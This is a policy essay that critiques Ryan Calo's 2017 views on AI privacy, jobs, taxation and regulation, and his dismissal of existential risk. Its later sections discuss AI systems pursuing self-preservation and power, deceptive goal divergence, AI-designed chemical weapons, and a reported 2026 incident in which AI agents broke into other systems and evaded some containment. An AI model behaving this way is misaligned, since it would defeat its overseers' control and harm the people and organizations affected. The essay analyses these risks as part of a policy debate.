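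Calo asks whether anyone wants to live under perfect enforcement of the law, leaving aside false alarms. In practice, there would be a huge number of them. If 10,000 of 100 million people are committing a crime, software that is right 99% of the time about both the guilty and the innocent would catch 9,900 offenders and flag about a million innocent people.

### Sharing data without exposing people

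Calo uses the term "data parity" for a competition problem. Machine learning needs data, and a handful of companies have far more of it than anyone else. Drawing on the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, Calo says that a developer can build a dataset, buy one, or use material that is easy to get, such as works in the public domain. Big institutions can afford to build or buy, while smaller ones must often use the easily available material, which may be biased. Researchers then leave universities for companies, and AI serves profit more than the public.

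Calo discusses unequal access to data under privacy because companies can cite their customers' privacy as a reason not to share data. They may be sincere, but refusing also protects their lead over competitors. This is one reason he distrusts industry ethics codes. He doesn't want to sacrifice privacy for equal access, so he points to two technical methods that might make both possible.

Differential privacy adds randomness so that nobody can learn much about any one person from a published result. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the randomized procedure that produces the result. For every set of possible results S,

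Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In a simple example, a researcher asks people whether they have shoplifted. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A shoplifter says "yes" three-quarters of the time and anyone else a quarter of the time, so e^ε, the ratio of the two, is 3, and a single "yes" is only weak evidence of shoplifting. If 30% of people say "yes", the researcher can still estimate that 10% have shoplifted, because 25% + ½ × 10% = 30%.

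The randomness reduces accuracy most in small datasets. That estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 100 people, and about 0.2 with a million. A startup that protects its few customers this way therefore loses much more accuracy than Google does. The method helps parity only if a large company lets others query its data or publishes protected results.

Federated training keeps data on users' devices. A phone downloads a model, improves it using local data, and sends back only the changes, which the company averages with those from other phones. Google was testing this in 2017. The changes can still leak information, so developers often add differential privacy. But Google keeps the improved model, and a university without access to millions of phones gains nothing. Outsiders would benefit if Google let them train models the same way, but that would take a legal duty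 or a payment. Calo recognizes this when he calls incentives the hard policy question.

Even if both methods worked perfectly, they would not solve the Target problem. Differential privacy hides whether a particular woman was in the training data, but it is designed to preserve the general pattern linking purchases to pregnancy. Anyone with her receipts can apply that pattern to her. Wider access to data would let more organizations make such guesses, so Calo's two privacy problems are harder to solve together than he acknowledges.

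### Has AI taken people's jobs?

Calo mostly reports other people's views on jobs. Machines have replaced workers since the Industrial Revolution, but many people expect AI to do it faster and in nearly every sector, which would make retraining and temporary unemployment benefits less useful. The Obama White House recommended a stronger safety net. Optimists expect new jobs to appear, or existing ones to improve as people concentrate on judgment and creativity. Others propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Calo praises only those who "wisely" ask for better data on automation.

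Calo's main example was the truck driver, but much of the concern in 2026 is about office jobs. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Overall unemployment was only 4.0% that month, though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

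Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give. One executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, while another may not mention AI to avoid bad publicity. Layoff counts also exclude graduates who were never hired.

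The white-collar gap includes those graduates, but it depends on assuming that hiring would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. Companies hired heavily after the pandemic, and interest rates then rose sharply at about the time chatbots became popular. The researchers call AI only a possible cause.

Workers' share of income has also fallen. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The cause can't be determined from this figure either. If pay stays at $50 and other income rises from $50 to $52, workers' share drops from 50% to about 49%, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers would need to know which companies adopted it, for which tasks, and how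 their hiring compared with that of similar companies. Calo was right to single out better data, which would be useful whichever of the other positions turns out to be correct.

### A tax on robots, or on profits?

Calo also asks how governments will raise revenue if income from work shrinks. In 1984 the U.S. Treasury observed that "inanimate objects are not required to file income tax returns". Bill Gates has said that a robot that takes a person's job should pay taxes. Critics reply that this would tax innovation.

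Suppose an employer replaces a worker paid $100,000 with software that costs $40,000. Payroll taxes on the salary came to $15,300, and a single worker with no other income would have owed roughly $13,000 in federal income tax. The employer also saves its half of the payroll taxes, so its profit rises by about $68,000, and corporate tax at 21% brings in about $14,000. Unless the worker finds a similar job, the government recovers about half of the lost revenue from the employer, plus any tax the software company and the shareholders pay.

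This supports taxing profits or investment income more heavily, but not necessarily taxing robots. A robot tax requires officials to decide what counts as a robot, and a spam filter might qualify under Calo's own loose definition of AI. The objection that a robot tax would slow innovation is also weaker than it looks, because payroll taxes already make a worker more expensive than software that does the same work for the price of the worker's wage. Calo doesn't consider either point.

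### Slow law and unprepared officials

Calo mostly rejects the common complaint that law can't keep up with technology. Some statutes do become outdated, such as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which Congress wrote before most people used the internet. But a rule doesn't have to mention a specific technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that applies to chatbots as well as newspaper advertisements.

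*Chatrie* suggests that the complaint has some merit. The ban on unreasonable searches isn't tied to any particular technology, yet the Supreme Court didn't rule on geofence warrants until ten years after Google received its first one in 2016. By then Google had moved the location data onto users' devices and said it could no longer answer such warrants. A broadly worded rule stays relevant, but someone still has to apply it to each new practice, which can take a decade.

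The FTC has moved faster. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC did this without a new law from Congress, which supports Calo's point.

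But subpoenas are only the start of an investigation. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company misled its customers, so a company that promises little about safety has little risk of a deception claim. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. For an AI model, the FTC needs experts to judge what safeguards were available and what they would have cost.

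Calo thinks the shortage of experts is the real problem. Agencies hire slowly and compete with companies that pay more. Officials who can't check a company's claims must either trust them or put off a decision. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings Institution, 2014), he proposed a federal body that would bring experts together and advise other agencies, courts and legislators. It would not write rules for robots, at least at first.

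By 2017, Calo presented the commission as one of several options. The others include an advisory committee on AI within an existing department, a larger White House science office, more support for Congress's research service, and technical staff in every branch of government. He also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress for about twenty years until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In his 2024 testimony, he recommended reviving that office and giving more money to expert bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Senators and witnesses at the same hearing discussed an independent AI agency that would license systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

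### From adviser to regulator

Members of Congress have since proposed a body with much more power. Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, and none has passed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

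Putting evaluators inside the companies most closely matches Calo's diagnosis, since officials could then see for themselves instead of relying on what companies tell them, but it would not make evaluators easier to recruit. The bills also depart from his earlier views. According to Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, Calo once said that "some omnibus AI law" was impossible and preferred to ask which existing legal assumptions AI had broken. The bills are narrower than an omnibus law, because they cover the most advanced models and leave sentencing software and hiring tools to other rules.

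Calo was less farsighted about measurement. In 2017 he doubted that detailed measures of AI progress would help officials much, according to Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?*, and thought they had a greater need for strong values and a general understanding of the technology. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and enforcing those limits would require measuring that growth.

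Governments can also influence AI without a regulator. Calo recommends that they fund research on AI's social effects and use purchasing contracts to demand privacy and security. A large enough buyer can change what companies offer everyone, but this works only if the buyer wants the right things. An agency that buys location data to avoid getting a warrant, for example, rewards companies for collecting it.

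### Should innovation go ahead by default?

Eight days after Calo posted his draft, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, which argued for "permissionless innovation". They would let developers go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and deal with any problems later. Calo didn't call for a general AI statute either, so the two sides disagreed less about legislation than their tone suggests. But he wanted government to start preparing, while Thierer and colleagues recommended patience.

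Waiting to regulate can have advantages. If Congress had legislated in 2017 to protect truck drivers, the law might have done nothing for the office workers people worry about now, and it could have delayed useful products. But waiting works only if officials notice the harm in time and can still undo it. They may not notice jobs that companies never create, and they can't make an intimate inference secret again once a company has sold it. Officials also have to judge whether a case for intervention is "compelling". Thierer and colleagues' approach therefore depends on the expertise that Calo wanted government to build, so even officials who accept their default have good reason to start hiring experts.

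## The argument against the "AI apocalypse"

Calo leaves most of the questions he raises open, but in Part III he takes a position on whether AI is an existential threat to humanity. He admits that if it is, work on sentencing software or driverless cars may amount to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

Calo concludes that AI does not pose an existential threat to humanity, at least not "in anything like the foreseeable future". He adds that dwelling on the idea could distract policymakers from the harms AI already causes and discourage investment in research on them. Still, he writes that if there is even a remote chance that AI will kill us, "perhaps we should pay some attention", and he calls how much attention a difficult policy question.

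Calo argues mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned about AI far more capable than humans across essentially all intellectual tasks. Bostrom doesn't think such an AI would inevitably turn on people, but he considers the danger acute enough to prepare for.

### How far away is human-level AI?

Calo agrees with critics who say that no known technique leads to a machine that rivals humans in every domain. A program can beat anyone at chess, but he wrote in 2017 that nothing in AI research pointed toward the full intelligence of even a "lower mammal". He also says the "mainstream AI community" believes that people are hundreds of years from understanding how to build a machine that can form an intent to harm.

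He cites no survey of researchers for this, although Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had posted one, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), seven months before the law review published his essay. Their paper cites one of Calo's earlier articles. In 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the same question to a much larger group in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

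| | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance that machines beat humans at every task | 2061 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every job | 2138 | 2116 |
| 50% chance that AI can prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines beat humans at every task | 5% | 5% |

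These forecasts are not very reliable. Machines that can do every task should soon be able to do every job, yet the respondents put the two about 70 years apart. In 2023, respondents asked for a date gave one 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the odds by given years implied 34 years. Only 21% of those invited replied in 2016, and only 15% in 2023. Still, the forecasts show that the field had no consensus on "hundreds of years". In 2016, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would beat humans at every task within nine years.

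The surveys asked only about performance, so Calo's sentence can be defended if he meant machines with intentions. His argument still fails, because a machine can be dangerous whether or not anyone agrees that it has intentions.

Calo also says that the warnings come "almost exclusively" from people who have never worked in AI, such as Bostrom, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He names the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as an exception in a footnote, and mentions meeting other established computer scientists who shared the fear. The 2016 survey suggests that they were not so exceptional. In it, 70% of respondents saw at least a moderately important problem in Russell's argument that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. However, 63% thought working on that problem at the time was less valuable than working on others in the field, which supports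 Calo's view of priorities better than anything he cites.

His claim that no path was visible has held up least well. In June 2017, two months before he posted his draft, Google researchers described the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, though few people saw where it would lead. Unlike most AI when Calo wrote, these models are not confined to single tasks.

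Researchers also moved up their forecasts of when machines would have an even chance of beating humans at every task. The date shifted by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. By the fall of 2023, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace and colleagues found that it had moved up to 2047. It is now much harder to say that nothing suggests such machines will arrive, though a forecast doesn't prove that they will.

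### Why would a machine want power?

Calo next claims that even a superintelligence would have no reason to seek world domination unless somebody programmed it to. He repeats a joke by Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, that computers don't have testosterone.

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on testosterone or anything like it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) lists several of these goals, including staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Suppose a laboratory gives a very capable system the task of curing malaria. The system will fail if somebody switches it off or reassigns it to another disease, and it will probably succeed sooner with more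 money and more computers. Power would therefore help the system even though nobody programmed it to want power.

This shows that power is useful, but not that a machine would seek it. A system that works on a task for an hour and then stops has little to gain from acquiring a data center. A system that expects its operators to catch it has a reason not to try, and developers can train against such behavior, though not yet reliably. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent rated only one of them, taking actions to attain power, as less likely than not. So although LeCun's joke doesn't rebut Bostrom's argument, Calo's conclusion had some support among researchers.

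### The paperclip problem

In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells an immensely powerful AI to make paperclips, and it destroys the Earth while mining for materials. Calo sees the appeal of the idea, since computers do what people tell them, not what people want. He compares it to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. But he doubts that one machine could be primitive enough to pursue a single arbitrary goal and also advanced enough to outwit all of humanity.

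Bostrom's reply, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence, meaning its skill at finding ways to reach a goal, can vary independently of its final goals. A chess program that can beat every grandmaster still has the goal of winning at chess, and making it stronger doesn't bring it any closer to abandoning that goal. In Calo's description, "primitive" applies to the machine's goal and "advanced" to its ability, so the two don't conflict.

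But the thesis is about what is possible, and Calo says only that he finds the combination unlikely. He has a good case, because developers train a language model on a vast amount of human writing and then train it further to do what people mean, rather than attaching one goal to an otherwise empty planning machine. A model clever enough to defeat humanity would have learned that people who order paperclips don't want the planet turned into them.

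A model could know what people want without caring about it, as a con artist does. It could also learn a goal close to the one its developers intended and behave well until it reaches a situation where the two goals diverge. That failure doesn't require a primitive goal, so Calo's objection doesn't apply to it. His complaint about the paperclip story is fair, but the story only illustrates a wider problem.

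### A footnote about simulations

Calo also claims that Bostrom contradicts himself. According to his footnote, Bostrom argued in 2003 that we are probably all living in a computer simulation created by our distant descendants. If AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to create the simulation, so Calo concludes that Bostrom "is wrong about something".

Bostrom's 2003 paper actually argues that at least one of three things is true. Almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of the survivors run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a simplified version. Let p be the share of civilizations that survive long enough, let n be the average number of simulations that each survivor runs, and suppose each simulation contains as many people as one real history. The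 share of all people who are simulated is then

pn / (pn + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand survives (p) and each survivor runs a million simulations (n), pn is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. That conclusion fails only if p or n is tiny. If AI usually destroys civilizations like ours, p could be tiny, which is the first of Bostrom's three possibilities, so extinction by AI is compatible with his argument. A person can also consistently give some probability to extinction and some to living in a simulation.

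### From a bad actor to the end of the world

Calo is more worried that a person or group might use AI to threaten all of society. He imagines attackers compromising nuclear security, destabilizing markets with trading algorithms, or using targeted misinformation to incite violence. But he thinks the path from such attacks to an existential threat is narrow and "for now the stuff of graphic novels".

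None of his examples involves biology or chemistry, which now cause much of the concern. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models could also give more people expert knowledge about pathogens while gene synthesis gets cheaper. In the 2023 survey, 73% of researchers said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern.

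To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody would still have to make the substance and spread it, and even a terrible epidemic would probably leave survivors. Calo may well be right that extinction is unlikely, but this matters less for policy than he implies. A government would try to prevent a pathogen from killing 50 million people with many of the same measures it would use against one that could kill everyone, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

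### Does fear of extinction crowd out other problems?

Calo considers opportunity cost the best argument against too much talk of an apocalypse. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who says the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world. He also repeats the information scientist Solon Barocas's warning about an "AI Policy Winter".

The focus of this distraction argument has changed over the years. In 2016, Calo and Kate Crawford wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". In the 2017 essay, Calo was concerned about policymakers and research funding, and by 2023, in an article for Undark, about the public.

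The *Undark* article responded to a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of people signed the statement, including AI executives. Calo accepts that most of them were sincere, but he argues that companies would benefit, because warning of a hypothetical threat costs them less than fixing biased products and because "doomsaying is great marketing". He predicts that efforts to reduce the risk would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs. He replies to those who want to address both kinds of harm that money and attention are finite.

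In 2017 Calo discounted the warnings partly because they came from people outside AI, but by 2023 he discounted them partly because they came from people inside it. Each objection is reasonable alone, but together they leave hardly anyone whose warning would count. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doesn't fit either description well, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The prediction about white papers has also held up poorly, now that three states have imposed legal duties on the largest developers.

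In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

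The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The only real hint of this came in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

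This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. It reveals little about the groups Calo named in 2016 and 2017. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one danger can't spend it on another, and a Senate committee has limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

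The evidence about lawmakers consists mostly of examples. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence that funders kept supporting organizations that work on present harms. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Neither subject shut out the other in these examples, but we can't tell from them how many more laws or grants would have addressed present harms if nobody had been discussing extinction.

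The two concerns also compete only in part. Several of Calo's own proposals, such as hiring technical experts and letting outsiders examine AI systems, would be useful whichever danger a government fears most. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that AI's present harms to society can themselves make existential risks worse.

Even perfect data on budgets would not show whether a danger gets too much attention, because that also depends on how big the danger is. If AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is eight lives, and a large research program would be hard to justify. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is 8 million lives, and the program is easy to justify as long as it has a reasonable chance of working. Calo's point about opportunity cost therefore depends on his earlier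 claims that the risk is remote, and those claims have weakened since 2017.

### What people picture when they picture AI

Calo thinks part of the fear comes from bad mental models. Americans grew up with decades of films and books in which AI is a threatening substitute for people, while many Japanese adults grew up with Astro Boy, a comic-book robot hero. He argues that policymakers owe it to the public to understand the technology accurately, and may need to help educate people about it.

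Calo's more practical concern is that people respond socially to machines that talk, even simple ones such as the Alexa and Siri of 2017. Companies could use this to influence children, and a home full of talking devices could reduce people's sense of solitude. These worries have held up well now that more than a billion people use AI.

It is less clear that films explain the fear of extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative dangers more vivid, but says that researchers still need to establish whether they do. Calo himself describes the danger in rather cinematic terms. He writes of a chance that AI will "wake up and kill us", and in 2023 he was still describing machines that gain consciousness or form a hostile intent. Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments require neither consciousness nor hostile intent. A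 policymaker who learned about the debate only from Part III would misunderstand what the other side fears.

### The case in 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the strongest current defense of an outlook like Calo's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their case doesn't depend on AI being weak, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though both transformed society. They see AI as a tool rather than a separate species, and think people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. More capable models weaken Calo's claim that no path to human-level AI is in sight, but they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which is more vulnerable to evidence that developers are losing control of AI.

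In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) writes in *Etzioni on AI* that he and the physicist Max Tegmark disagreed in a debate over whether OpenAI's case involved rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

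In UW News' *Q&A* (September 2026), Calo said the timing made him "a little skeptical". He wondered whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. "But yes," he added, "this sort of emergent behavior is concerning." His colleague Noah Smith said the public still knew too little about "the cage the beast was in" to judge the wider risk. In 2023 Calo had seen no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could "circumvent our every effort to contain it". The 2026 agents got past some efforts to contain them, but not all.
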